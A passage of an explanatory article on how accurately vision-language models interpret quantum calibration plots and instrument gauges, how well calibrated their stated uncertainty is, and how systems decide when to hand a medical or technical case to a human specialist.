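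GPT-5.4 described the plots best but classified only about half the outcomes correctly. In one example, two panels should have shown a qubit in two different states. GPT-5.4 accurately described two overlapping clusters of points in each panel but wrongly concluded that the experiment had succeeded. It missed that the points were split between the clusters in nearly the same proportions in both panels, 80/20 and 76/24, which meant that the pulse intended to excite the qubit had done nothing.

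In most of their mistakes, the models judged the result too favourably. When an experiment had run with poor settings, they called the result "expected behaviour" 61% of the time. Cao and colleagues divided the samples into 87 types of success and failure. Every untuned model scored below 10% at classifying the outcome on 24 of these types, all of them failures.

The gap between 90.9 and 52.7 somewhat exaggerates the difference in skill. Descriptions could earn partial credit, but outcomes had to match one of four labels exactly, and the boundaries between the three labels for bad outcomes are debatable. GPT-5.4 identified a problem with the failed pulse but scored zero because it chose "suboptimal parameters" and the key said "anomalous behaviour". GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also drafted the answer key from experts' notes and graded part of each description, which could favour them on the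 description task.

### Can the fitted curve be trusted?

For the fit question, a model had to choose "reliable", "unreliable" or, for plots without a curve, "no fit". Calling a plot without a curve "unreliable" does little harm, but calling a bad fit "reliable" can send a wrong number to the next experiment. The rate of this second error ranged from 6% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 74% for the open-weight InternVL3-38B.

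GPT-5.4 may be better at judging fits than its 54.7% overall accuracy suggests, because about 77 of the 243 samples had no curve to judge. It made about 110 errors, and up to 77 of them could be on those samples. That leaves at least 33 errors on the 166 samples with a curve, or at least 20%. Gemini 3.1 Pro made about 38 errors and never called a plot without a curve "unreliable". If nearly all its errors were on plots with a curve, its error rate there was about 23%. The 30-point gap in overall accuracy between the two models could therefore come largely from how well they recognise when there is no fit to judge.

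Good data can make a bad fit look convincing. One sample mapped how the frequency of a coupler, a component that links qubits, changed with voltage. The map showed clear bright bands, but the fitted curves missed them in important places. GPT-5.4 called the fit reliable because the curves "closely follow the bright spectroscopy features", even though it extracted the positions and frequencies of the bands correctly.

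A laboratory with the raw measurements can also check the fit with software that calculates how far each point lies from the curve and looks for a pattern in these distances. Beating would make the distances form waves. Cao and colleagues see vision-language models as an addition to such checks, because a fit assumes a formula and may not reveal when the formula is wrong.

### Doubt about the data and doubt about the reading

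"This fit is unreliable" is a judgement about the experiment, and the model can be right or wrong about it, like any other answer. A model that correctly rejects a fit may be certain or merely guessing. Its own confidence concerns the chance that its judgement is right, and an automated laboratory needs both to decide what to do next:

| | Model is sure of its judgement | Model is unsure |
|---|---|---|
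| Judges the fit reliable | Use the fitted value | Ask a physicist before using the value |
| Judges the fit unreliable | Repeat the experiment with new settings | Ask a physicist before spending time on a repeat |

A laboratory that had only the model's judgement of each fit would have to treat every answer the same way, so errors would build up. If a model judges each fit correctly 90.5% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of ten correct judgements in a row is 37% (0.905¹⁰). At Gemini 3.1 Pro's 84.4%, it is 18%. A real laboratory would probably see fewer failed experiments than this test contained, which could change these figures, but one bad value can spoil several later experiments.

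The 90.5% measures how well the tuned model judged fits. Cao and colleagues did not ask the models for their confidence, so the result does not show whether the tuned model could identify which of its judgements were wrong.

Contradictions between a model's answers might help identify unreliable readings. In three of the four failures that Cao and colleagues published in detail, the model called the fit unreliable in one conversation and diagnosed success in another. A laboratory could ask both questions and refer the plot to a physicist whenever the answers conflict. This rule would have missed the fourth failure, the coupler, where both answers were wrong. And because the four examples were hand-picked and all failures, we can't use them to estimate how many sound readings the rule would send to a physicist unnecessarily.

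### Showing the model labelled plots

Physicists often compare a new plot with earlier ones whose outcome they know. To let the models do the same, Cao and colleagues gave them one labelled plot for each possible outcome of the experiment. The table shows how this affected the models' diagnosis scores.

| Model | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.2 | 89.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.5 | 89.4 |
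| Gemma-4-31B (open-weight) | 62.1 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3 | 81.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (open-weight) | 55.6 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (open-weight) | 52.3 | 33.9 |
| Ising Calibration 1 (open-weight) | 75.3 | 42.4 |

All seven commercial models improved when given examples, but most open-weight models got worse, including the tuned one, which had the highest score without examples. The number of pictures alone does not explain this. In another test, on four experiments with five possible outcomes each, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 44% with no examples to 85% with five. Qwen3.5-9B rose from 32% to 44% with one example, then fell to 23% with five, close to guessing. A laboratory should therefore test whether examples help its own model before relying on them.

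Examples also helped most models extract physical quantities, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 71.5 to 84.5. That result is less useful in practice because the single example always showed the same type of outcome as the new plot, and a laboratory would not know which type to choose. If the example was a failure whose values were marked "unreliable", it also revealed much of the answer.

Nobody gave the models examples for the fit question, so the large gains in diagnosis may not carry over to judging fits.

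### The tuned model and its maker

NVIDIA led the work on the benchmark and built the tuned model, so it had an interest in a test on which tuning improves results. It trained the model on simulated plots covering all 22 kinds of experiment. None of the test images were in the training data, but the simulators copied the format and failures of the laboratories' real data, so the training plots closely resembled the test plots. The model's accuracy on the fit question rose from 52.7% before tuning to 90.5% after.

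In a separate experiment, Cao and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3.5-9B on nine kinds of experiment and tested it on others, which gives a better idea of what happens with unfamiliar plots. Accuracy on the fit question rose from 29% to about 60%. The improvement is large, but a laboratory with a new type of experiment should not expect 90%.

In July 2026, a post on NVIDIA's *Ising* page advertised Ising Calibration 1.5, a successor that learns better from examples. NVIDIA reports that without examples it averages 74.5 over the six tasks, almost the same as the original's 74.7. NVIDIA also cautions that the benchmark validates a model in one domain and does not measure broad capability. The generalist models in the comparison date from April 2026 or earlier, and stronger ones have come out since.

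### Reading a gauge that stands still

Reading a gauge takes much less training than interpreting a Ramsey plot. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MeasureBench, a set of 1,272 real and 1,170 synthetic images of instruments such as pressure gauges, rulers, clocks and water meters. Because people cannot read a pointer exactly, any answer within an agreed range counted as correct. For a pressure of 64 psi, for example, the range was 62 to 66 psi.

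Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of 18 models, read 30.2% of the real images correctly, and GPT-5 read 19.8%. Gemini got the unit right 96% of the time, so it usually identified what the instrument measured. It read 80% of digital displays correctly but only 32% of dials, 22% of straight scales and 4% of instruments that combine several displays.

Many errors were small slips that had a large effect on the reading, such as placing the pointer one mark too far along or miscounting the marks between two numbers. Others came from a bias towards certain answers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B favoured multiples of ten, although the true readings were spread fairly smoothly. The larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered "10:10" for 73% of the real clocks, so agreement among its repeated answers would be little evidence that they were correct.

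A model could also reach a correct reading through faulty reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro miscounted the marks on a measuring cylinder, then made a second mistake that cancelled the first. Step-by-step instructions explained how to use the scale but raised the model's accuracy by less than two points, which suggests that it had trouble seeing the scale. Specialist software was not a safe alternative, as one program built to read gauges read only 8.5% of a set of real dials correctly because they looked different from those it was built for.

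Newer models do better on some tests. Graesser and Xu (2026), in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, report gauge-reading success rates of 67% for the generalist Gemini 3 Flash and 93% for a Google model made for robots. The robotics model zoomed in on the gauge and used code to measure it. Google tested the models on its own images, so these figures cannot be compared with those from MeasureBench.

Models still struggle to read instruments at real industrial sites. *InSituMeasure* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 2,922 tasks with photographs from industrial monitoring. Even counting the best of five runs, the top model got both the value and the unit right only 25.7% of the time. Most errors came from awkward camera angles, dirt, reflections and hidden pointers, often in combination. For oil-level gauges, some models answered with words printed nearby, such as "STOP".

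Shen and colleagues also sorted readings by high or low confidence and included gauges that nobody could read because the pointer or scale was hidden. Models often gave a value for these anyway. The best model scored 51.8% on F1, a combined measure of how well its confidence matched its results. That score is poor, but it doesn't show what share of the model's high-confidence readings were wrong, which an operator would need to know.

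### Following a gauge that moves

Fu, Santos-Martín and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Motion*, filmed three instruments while a testing machine moved them at set speeds. One had a circular dial, one a straight scale, and one a Vernier scale, which has a second, sliding scale that shows fractions of a division. They made 18 videos of each instrument. The reading rose steadily in some videos, fell in others, and rose and then fell in the rest. The time was shown by an on-screen clock, which all the models could read almost perfectly.

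GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.3 Instant, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash received five frames per second. To pass, a model needed an average error of at most 5% and a correlation of at least 0.95 with the true readings. It needed both because a model can meet either one alone and still misread the gauge. If a gauge rises steadily from 0 to 10 and a model reports half the true value throughout, the correlation is 1, but the average error is 2.5, or 25% of the scale. If the gauge moves only from 5.0 to 5.4, a model that always answers 5.0 has an average error of just 2%, although it has missed the movement.

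The only pass in any setting was by GPT-5.4 Thinking, when the straight gauge moved in a single direction. To see how much results varied, Fu and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash ten times in one setting. Its average error was 14%, plus or minus 3.5 percentage points, and its correlation was 0.61. On a gauge from 0 to 10 bar, an error of 14% of the scale would be 1.4 bar.

Some models repeated one value while the pointer moved. Others held a value for several frames and then jumped, or followed the movement at the wrong speed. When the reading on one gauge rose and then fell, GPT-5.4 Thinking and Gemini 3 Pro reported a steady rise throughout. The frames the models received showed the pointer in a new place each time, so Fu and colleagues suspect that the models relied on only a few of them.

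The repeated value is the most misleading of these errors, because a steady reading makes the machine look stable. Fu and colleagues recommend software that rejects physically impossible changes. Such software could catch a sudden jump, but not a flat line or a reading that rises too slowly, because neither involves an impossible change. An independent sensor, or a simple program that detects whether the pointer has moved, would be a better check for those errors.

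### A number needs an interval

For a numerical reading, "90% sure" is incomplete without a margin. A model may be 90% sure that a pressure is within 1 bar of 6.4 bar but only 20% sure that it is within 0.1 bar. The model should state an interval, such as "6.4 bar, with a 90% chance of being between 5.4 and 7.4".

A tester can check such intervals on gauges whose true values are known. For true value yᵢ and an interval from lᵢ to uᵢ,

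share containing the truth = (number of readings with lᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ uᵢ) / n

For well-calibrated 90% intervals, this share should be close to 90%. Statisticians call this share coverage. It is unrelated to the share of answers that pass an acceptance threshold.

Suppose a model reads ten pressure gauges that run from 0 to 10 bar and gives each reading a 90% interval of ±0.2 bar. Seven intervals contain the true pressure. These are the other three:

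| True pressure | Model's reading | 90% interval | Distance outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 5.0 | 4.8 to 5.2 | 0.2 |
| 8.7 | 9.0 | 8.8 to 9.2 | 0.1 |
| 6.1 | 7.1 | 6.9 to 7.3 | 0.8 |

The model looks overconfident, but ten readings are too few to be sure, because a perfectly calibrated model would do this badly about 7% of the time. If 70 out of 100 intervals contained the true value, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

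Intervals must also be narrow enough to use. A model that answered "0 to 10 bar" every time would always be right. The Winkler score penalises both faults:

score = (u − l) + (2/α) · (distance from the true value to the interval)

Lower scores are better. α is the share of intervals allowed to miss, here 0.1. The average score for the ten readings is 0.4 + 20 × (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.8) / 10 = 2.6. Answering "0 to 10" every time would score 10.

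*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) describes how labelled readings can also be used to correct the intervals. For each reading, the tester records how far the truth lies outside the interval, counting the distance to the nearest end as negative if the truth lies inside. The tester then sorts these distances from smallest to largest and takes the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, where n is the number of readings. With these ten readings, that is the tenth distance, 0.8 bar, so the tester widens every interval by 0.8 bar on each side, to ±1.0 bar. The score on the same ten readings improves to 2.0. For new gauges from the same source, the corrected intervals will contain the truth at least 90% of the time on average, though not necessarily for each type of gauge.

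One bad error has made all the intervals five times as wide. The model probably misread the 6 on that dial as a 7, while its other errors were a few tenths of a bar at most. A single interval suits small errors in locating the pointer. When the model can't identify which number the pointer has passed, "6.1 or 7.1" would be a more useful answer than an interval from 6.1 to 8.1.

Curve fits have a related problem, because the margin of error that software can give for the frequency in a Ramsey experiment normally assumes that the formula is right. If the signal shows beating, the margin could be narrow and still meaningless, so the laboratory has to judge the fit before using the margin.

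### Whether anyone has tested the intervals

Nobody appears to have published this test for generalist models reading gauges or device calibration plots. No model in the gauge and quantum hardware studies above was asked for intervals. The closest evidence, from text questions, is discouraging.

In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to estimate 400 statistics about health, personality and jobs, and to give a 95% interval for each. Between 9% and 44% of the intervals contained the true value, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did. The share was 43% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 20% for GPT-5.2. More reasoning produced wider intervals on average, but the wider intervals did not reliably contain the true value more often.

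A correction similar to the one above brought most results close to 95% but reduced precision. If the errors followed a bell curve, Claude Opus 4.5's intervals would have to be about 3.5 times as wide to reach 95%, and GPT-5.2's nearly eight times as wide.

Asking a model for 99% intervals instead of 90% intervals may give an operator almost no extra protection. Epstein and colleagues had small models estimate quantities to the nearest power of ten, such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. GPT-4o-mini's 90% intervals contained the answer 63% of the time, and its 99% intervals contained it 64% of the time.

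These errors came mostly from not knowing a fact, while a gauge reader's errors come from misjudging where the pointer is or misreading the scale, so the figures may not apply to gauges. Existing images would be enough to test this. MeasureBench's synthetic images have exactly known readings, and the videos of moving gauges have reference values accurate to within 0.5% of the scale. A tester using the videos should count results per video, not per frame.

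## Handing a case to a human specialist

An unsure model should hand a case over only if somebody else is likely to read it better. Acceptance thresholds are based only on how well the model is likely to read the case. Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to each referral and doesn't account for specialists' mistakes, which often occur on the same cases as the model's.

### Comparing the model with the specialist

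Let p be the chance that the model is right about a case, and s the chance that the specialist is right about the same case. As before, E is the penalty for an error and R the penalty for a referral. Using the model's answer has an expected penalty of E(1 − p), and deferring has one of R + E(1 − s). Deferring is therefore better when

s − p > R/E

If the specialist is always right, s is 1 and this becomes Chow's rule. For the hospital that counts an error as 20 times as bad as a referral, R/E is 0.05, so the specialist must be at least five percentage points more likely to be right. Here are two invented cases:

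| | Model right, p | Specialist right, s | Penalty if the model answers | Penalty if it defers | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint bone lesion | 45% | 40% | 11.0 | 13.0 | Model answers |
| Ordinary chest X-ray | 90% | 98% | 2.0 | 1.4 | Defer |

No threshold on the model's confidence works for both cases, because any threshold that defers the chest X-ray also defers the bone lesion. But the rule compares only the model and the specialist, and when the odds are as poor as they are for the bone lesion, a biopsy or another scan may be better than relying on either. The rule also applies when the specialist is software, such as a structure generator for mass spectra.

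Estimating s is the difficult part, because a specialist's average accuracy is not their accuracy on the cases a model defers. Konuk, Welch and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, studied ultrasound images of ovarian tumours and found that doctors also made more errors on cases where the AI was less certain.

### Training the model and the deferral rule together

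Learning to defer builds the comparison into training. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel introduced the term in 2018, and Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag published an influential version in 2020. Their classifier has one output for each possible diagnosis and an extra one for "defer". Besides the true diagnosis y, each training case needs a specialist's answer. The loss for one case is

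−log q(y) − h · log q(defer)

where the outputs q add up to 1, and h is 1 if the specialist was right and 0 if not. For a given kind of case, let P(y) be the probability of diagnosis y and s the specialist's chance of being right. The average loss is then lowest when

q(y) = P(y) / (1 + s) and q(defer) = s / (1 + s)

The system chooses the option with the largest output, so it defers when s is greater than the probability of the most likely diagnosis. This is the rule above with a referral penalty of zero. If the most likely diagnosis has a probability of 60% and the specialist is right 80% of the time, the outputs are 0.33 for that diagnosis and 0.44 for deferral, so the system defers.

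Training both parts together lets the model concentrate on cases that people read badly, but it requires access to the model's weights and a specialist's answers to a large set of training cases. The resulting rule suits the specialists who supplied those answers.

### CoDoC

Other researchers left the AI unchanged and worked only on the handover. AuntMinnieEurope's *Why radiologists and AI must work together on breast cancer screening* describes a retrospective German study of a two-step "decision-referral" model, using nearly 1.2 million mammograms. Google DeepMind and Google Research followed in 2023 with CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow).

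CoDoC learns from the AI's score, the clinicians' opinion and the true outcome for each past case. It doesn't need the images or the AI's weights. It estimates whether the AI or the clinicians have been more accurate at each score. For example, if clinicians were right on 90% of past mammograms with a middling score and the AI on 80%, CoDoC defers new mammograms with similar scores to clinicians.

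*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2023) compared CoDoC with standard practice in a UK screening programme, where two people read each mammogram and a further opinion settles disagreements. CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% without missing more cancers, and it reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. It also reduced false positives in tuberculosis screening by 5% to 15% for three of five commercial AI systems.

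These results came from stored cases, and Google DeepMind (2023) called the medical settings hypothetical. The AI systems were also specialist software that produced graded scores. A hospital could in principle apply the same method to the confidence stated by GPT, Claude or Gemini, because the method doesn't need their weights. But a model that gives nearly every case the same confidence, as MedGemma-27B did with tissue slides, would give CoDoC almost no basis for choosing which cases to hand to a specialist.

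### How many cases to refer

Konuk and colleagues wanted to know how the number of referrals affects the errors that patients experience. They added the model's errors on the cases it kept to the doctors' errors on the cases it deferred:

joint error rate = (model's errors on accepted cases + doctors' errors on deferred cases) / all cases

The data came from 3,652 patients at 20 centres in eight countries, and tissue analysis supplied the true diagnosis. About 14 doctors had assessed each patient's examination, so the researchers could calculate what would have happened at any threshold. They tested seven versions of a specialist image classifier.

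The best combinations of AI and doctors did better than either alone. On images from unfamiliar ultrasound devices, they scored about 4% higher on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed tumours and false alarms, and took 75% less of the doctors' time. Past a certain point, referring more cases to doctors made the results worse. For patients from the same centres as the training data, one version did best when it referred 40% of cases and another when it referred 5%.

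The version that needed to refer only 5% of cases used temperature scaling. It scored unimpressively on expected calibration error (ECE) and several other standard measures, but worked best in combination with doctors. These are best-case results, because Konuk and colleagues chose the best referral share after seeing the outcomes. The doctors also didn't know that an AI had deferred the images to them, and knowing this might have changed how they read them.

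### Mammography since 2025

Screening programmes often use a risk score to assign examinations to readers. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study by Moshina and colleagues of 30,724 examinations. Software would read each examination first, and a radiologist would read only those with a high risk score. On stored examinations, this approach would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

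The software in that plan refers a case when it detects possible cancer, not when its confidence is low. Its most dangerous answers are therefore confident "no cancer" results, because no radiologist would check them.

Sweden's MASAI trial tested a more cautious arrangement by randomly assigning about 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard screening. In the AI-supported group, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, and the software's risk score determined whether a second radiologist also read it. In results published in 2025, the AI-supported group had 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, with 44% fewer readings. This is much stronger evidence than a calculation on stored images, but it concerns specialist software and the choice between one human reader and two.

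A study from December 2026 comes closer to a handover based on uncertainty. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that Manisha Bahl of Massachusetts General Hospital and colleagues gave radiologists software that sorts mammograms into three zones. In two zones, the software marks its positive or negative prediction as reliable. In the third, it suggests that radiologists rely on their own assessment. Radiologists found 61.7% of cancers unaided, 73.3% with standard AI and 95% with the three-zone software (the article's summary gives 93%). Specificity, the share of cancer-free women they correctly cleared, did not differ significantly.

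The set must have contained a far higher proportion of cancers than a screening clinic sees. When the unaided radiologists judged a mammogram cancer-free, they were right only 66% of the time, whereas fewer than 1 in 100 women screened have cancer. The figures also pool all three zones, so they don't separate the benefit of handing over uncertain cases from the benefit of better advice on the others. Bahl called for larger studies in varied screening populations.

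### Abstaining on one finding

A chest X-ray can show several problems at once, and software can be more confident about some than others. Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms*, built specialist software that reports four findings: an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, fluid in the lungs, and consolidation, where something other than air fills part of the lung. It measures uncertainty about each finding by the entropy of its probability, which the agreement score for ultrasound cases also uses.

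With natural logarithms, entropy peaks at 0.693, when the probability is 0.5. A threshold of 0.69 withholds only probabilities between about 0.46 and 0.54, while a threshold of 0.58 withholds those between about 0.27 and 0.73.

On one collection, the software withheld 3% of answers or fewer for each finding, and little changed. On another, it withheld 43% of its answers about consolidation. The chance that an X-ray with consolidation scored higher than one without it fell from 73% for the full set to 68% for the remaining answers.

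Later versions of the study report clearer gains. According to Yesil's *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors* (2026), balanced accuracy in the published version rose by 0.07 to 0.09 for all four findings on that second collection, with 30% of answers withheld. The research group's June revision, ApartsinProjects' *Selective Multipathology Chest X-Ray Classification via Rejection Mechanisms (R3)* (2026), gives a range of 0.04 to 0.09. Both ranges cover only the answers the software kept. The gain for patients is unknown without radiologists' readings of the withheld findings.

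If software withholds 30% of its answers, radiologists may still have to open more than 30% of X-rays, because the software gives several answers per X-ray. If it withholds each of four findings independently 30% of the time, then 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, of X-rays have at least one withheld finding. Doubts about the same image probably tend to coincide, which would lower that share, but a radiologist who opens an X-ray to check one finding will normally have to look at the rest of the image as well.

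### Specialists are overconfident too

The Israeli study of hard X-rays shows how low s can be. Eyal Bercovich (University of Haifa and Rambam hospital) and Rakefet Ackerman (Technion) led the study and published it in *Radiology* in 2026. According to גואטה, 28 radiologists and 50 other clinicians, including orthopaedic surgeons and paediatricians, judged whether bone X-rays showed a tumour or normal bone. They started with three practice images, then judged 48 hospital images of varying difficulty. The participants made 2,806 decisions.

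On the hardest X-rays, about 37% of diagnoses by radiologists and other clinicians were right, while average confidence stayed around 80%. Tossing a coin between "tumour" and "normal" would get about 50% right, so something in these X-rays pointed people towards the wrong answer. Because the 37% includes other clinicians and covers only the hard cases, it is not a fair estimate of how a radiologist does on an ordinary day.

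In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* (2023), interns got 65% of easy cases right and 40% of hard ones, but their average confidence fell only from 6.3 to 5.4. Confidence explained 18% of the variation in accuracy on easy cases and 2% on hard ones. Feedback improved the match between confidence and accuracy on easy cases but not on hard ones. *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology* (2026) found overconfidence at every career stage. On ten melanoma cases, participants were right 62.8% of the time, but their average confidence was 69.2%. In 12.1% of the readings, they missed the cancer and recommended doing nothing.

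A hospital should therefore estimate s from specialists' past accuracy on similar cases, rather than ask them how sure they are. This matters most for the cases a good handover system sends to specialists, which are mostly hard.

### Good and bad advice from a language model

A handover often includes the model's own suggestion, which can change the specialist's decision. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study of this effect by Jiyoung Song of Seoul National University Hospital and colleagues, published in *Radiology* in August 2026. Ten readers evaluated 100 chest cases from X-ray, CT, MRI or PET imaging, with help from either GPT-5 or GPT-4o. GPT-5 received clinical details and a radiologist's written description of the images, and got 76% of cases right. GPT-4o received the same clinical details but the images instead of a description,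 and got 27% right.

Song and colleagues report odds ratios, which say how much a factor multiplies the odds of an outcome:

| Factor | Outcome | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Higher model confidence | Reader handles the advice well | 3.82 |
| More reader expertise | Reader handles the advice well | 2.06 |
| Better written rationale | Reader rejects right advice | 0.79 |
| Better written rationale | Reader accepts wrong advice | 1.71 |
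| More reader expertise | Reader accepts wrong advice | 0.54 |
| Higher reader confidence | Reader accepts wrong advice | 0.80 |

Suppose a reader accepts wrong advice 40% of the time, which is odds of 2 to 3. Multiplying the odds by 1.71 raises the rate to 53%, and multiplying them by 0.54 lowers it to 26%. A good rationale therefore helps when the model is right but does harm when it is wrong, and expertise reduces that harm. The model's confidence affected experts less than it affected other readers.

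Two cases show how a model's answer can mislead readers or correct them. One patient had a rare, usually benign tumour of the lining around the lung. The model suggested a cancer called synovial sarcoma. Its rationale scored four out of five for quality, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis. Another patient had mucormycosis, a dangerous fungal infection. Three of five readers first chose a wrong diagnosis, but all five chose the right one after reading the model's explanation.

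The jump from 27% to 76% does not show how much the written descriptions helped, because the model also changed. A brain MRI study reported by AuntMinnie is better evidence. Twelve readers, from neuroradiologists to trainees without formal radiology training, described 40 scans, and the same three language models worked from each description. The models' accuracy closely followed the quality of the descriptions, so a language model is a poor substitute for referral when the person describing the scan can't read it well. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier.

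If a model defers when it is likely to be wrong, its suggestions will be wrong more often in deferred cases than in others, and a persuasive rationale will mislead the specialist more often. It is safer for the specialist to record a diagnosis before seeing the model's suggestion. The specialist can still change the diagnosis afterwards, as the readers did with mucormycosis, and the hospital can see whether the advice helped.

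### What a handover test must record

Suppose a model and a specialist both read the same 1,000 cases without seeing each other's answers:

| | Specialist right | Specialist wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 600 | 100 |
| Model wrong | 200 | 100 |

Deferring corrects an error in 200 cases and introduces one in 100. In the other 700, it only costs the specialist's time. From these counts, a tester can calculate:

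- **referral load**, the share of all cases that the model defers;
- **specialist accuracy on the deferred cases**, which may be well below the specialist's average;
- **missed handovers**, the cases that the model answered wrongly and the specialist would have got right;
- **needless handovers**, the deferred cases in which the specialist did no better than the model would have.

Three ways of using the same model differ in which cases they defer to a specialist. The first defers none. The second defers 300, including 160 of the 200 that a handover would correct. Of the other 140, the model and the specialist both get 60 right and both get 60 wrong, and only the model gets the remaining 20 right. The third defers every case except 20 easy ones that both get right.

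| | Never defers | Defers selectively | Defers nearly everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral load | 0% | 30% | 98% |
| Selective risk | 30% | 11% | 0% |
| Specialist accuracy on deferred cases | None deferred | 73% | 80% |
| Missed handovers | 200 | 40 | 0 |
| Needless handovers, share of deferred | None deferred | 47% | 80% |
| Wrong final answers | 300 | 160 | 200 |
| Total penalty (20 per error, 1 per referral) | 6,000 | 3,500 | 4,980 |

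The model that defers nearly everything makes no errors on the answers it keeps and misses no handovers. But patients still get 200 wrong diagnoses, as many as if the specialist had read every case alone, and the specialist saves only 2% of the work. Its 0% error rate also rests on only 20 answers. The selective model gets 11% of the answers it keeps wrong, but patients get 40 fewer wrong diagnoses. Konuk and colleagues likewise criticize tests that ignore deferred cases, because they make "always abstain" look like the best strategy. RadLE 2.0's handover readiness index avoids this problem by also counting the share of cases that a model handles alone.

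Missed handovers are easy to overlook because specialists don't normally see the cases a model accepts. In a test, specialists should read all the cases. Once the model is in use, they can read a random sample of the accepted cases, mixed with the referrals so that they don't know which are which.

The test must also record whether the specialist sees the image alone or with the model's answer, confidence or explanation. Specialists' accuracy may change when they can see the model's suggestion. A tester can vary the display at random, as *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* did with 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases. Some had no help, and the others saw GPT-4's advice as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five or a step-by-step explanation. A handover test would also need a group whose only help is the reason for the referral,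 such as "no earlier scan for comparison".
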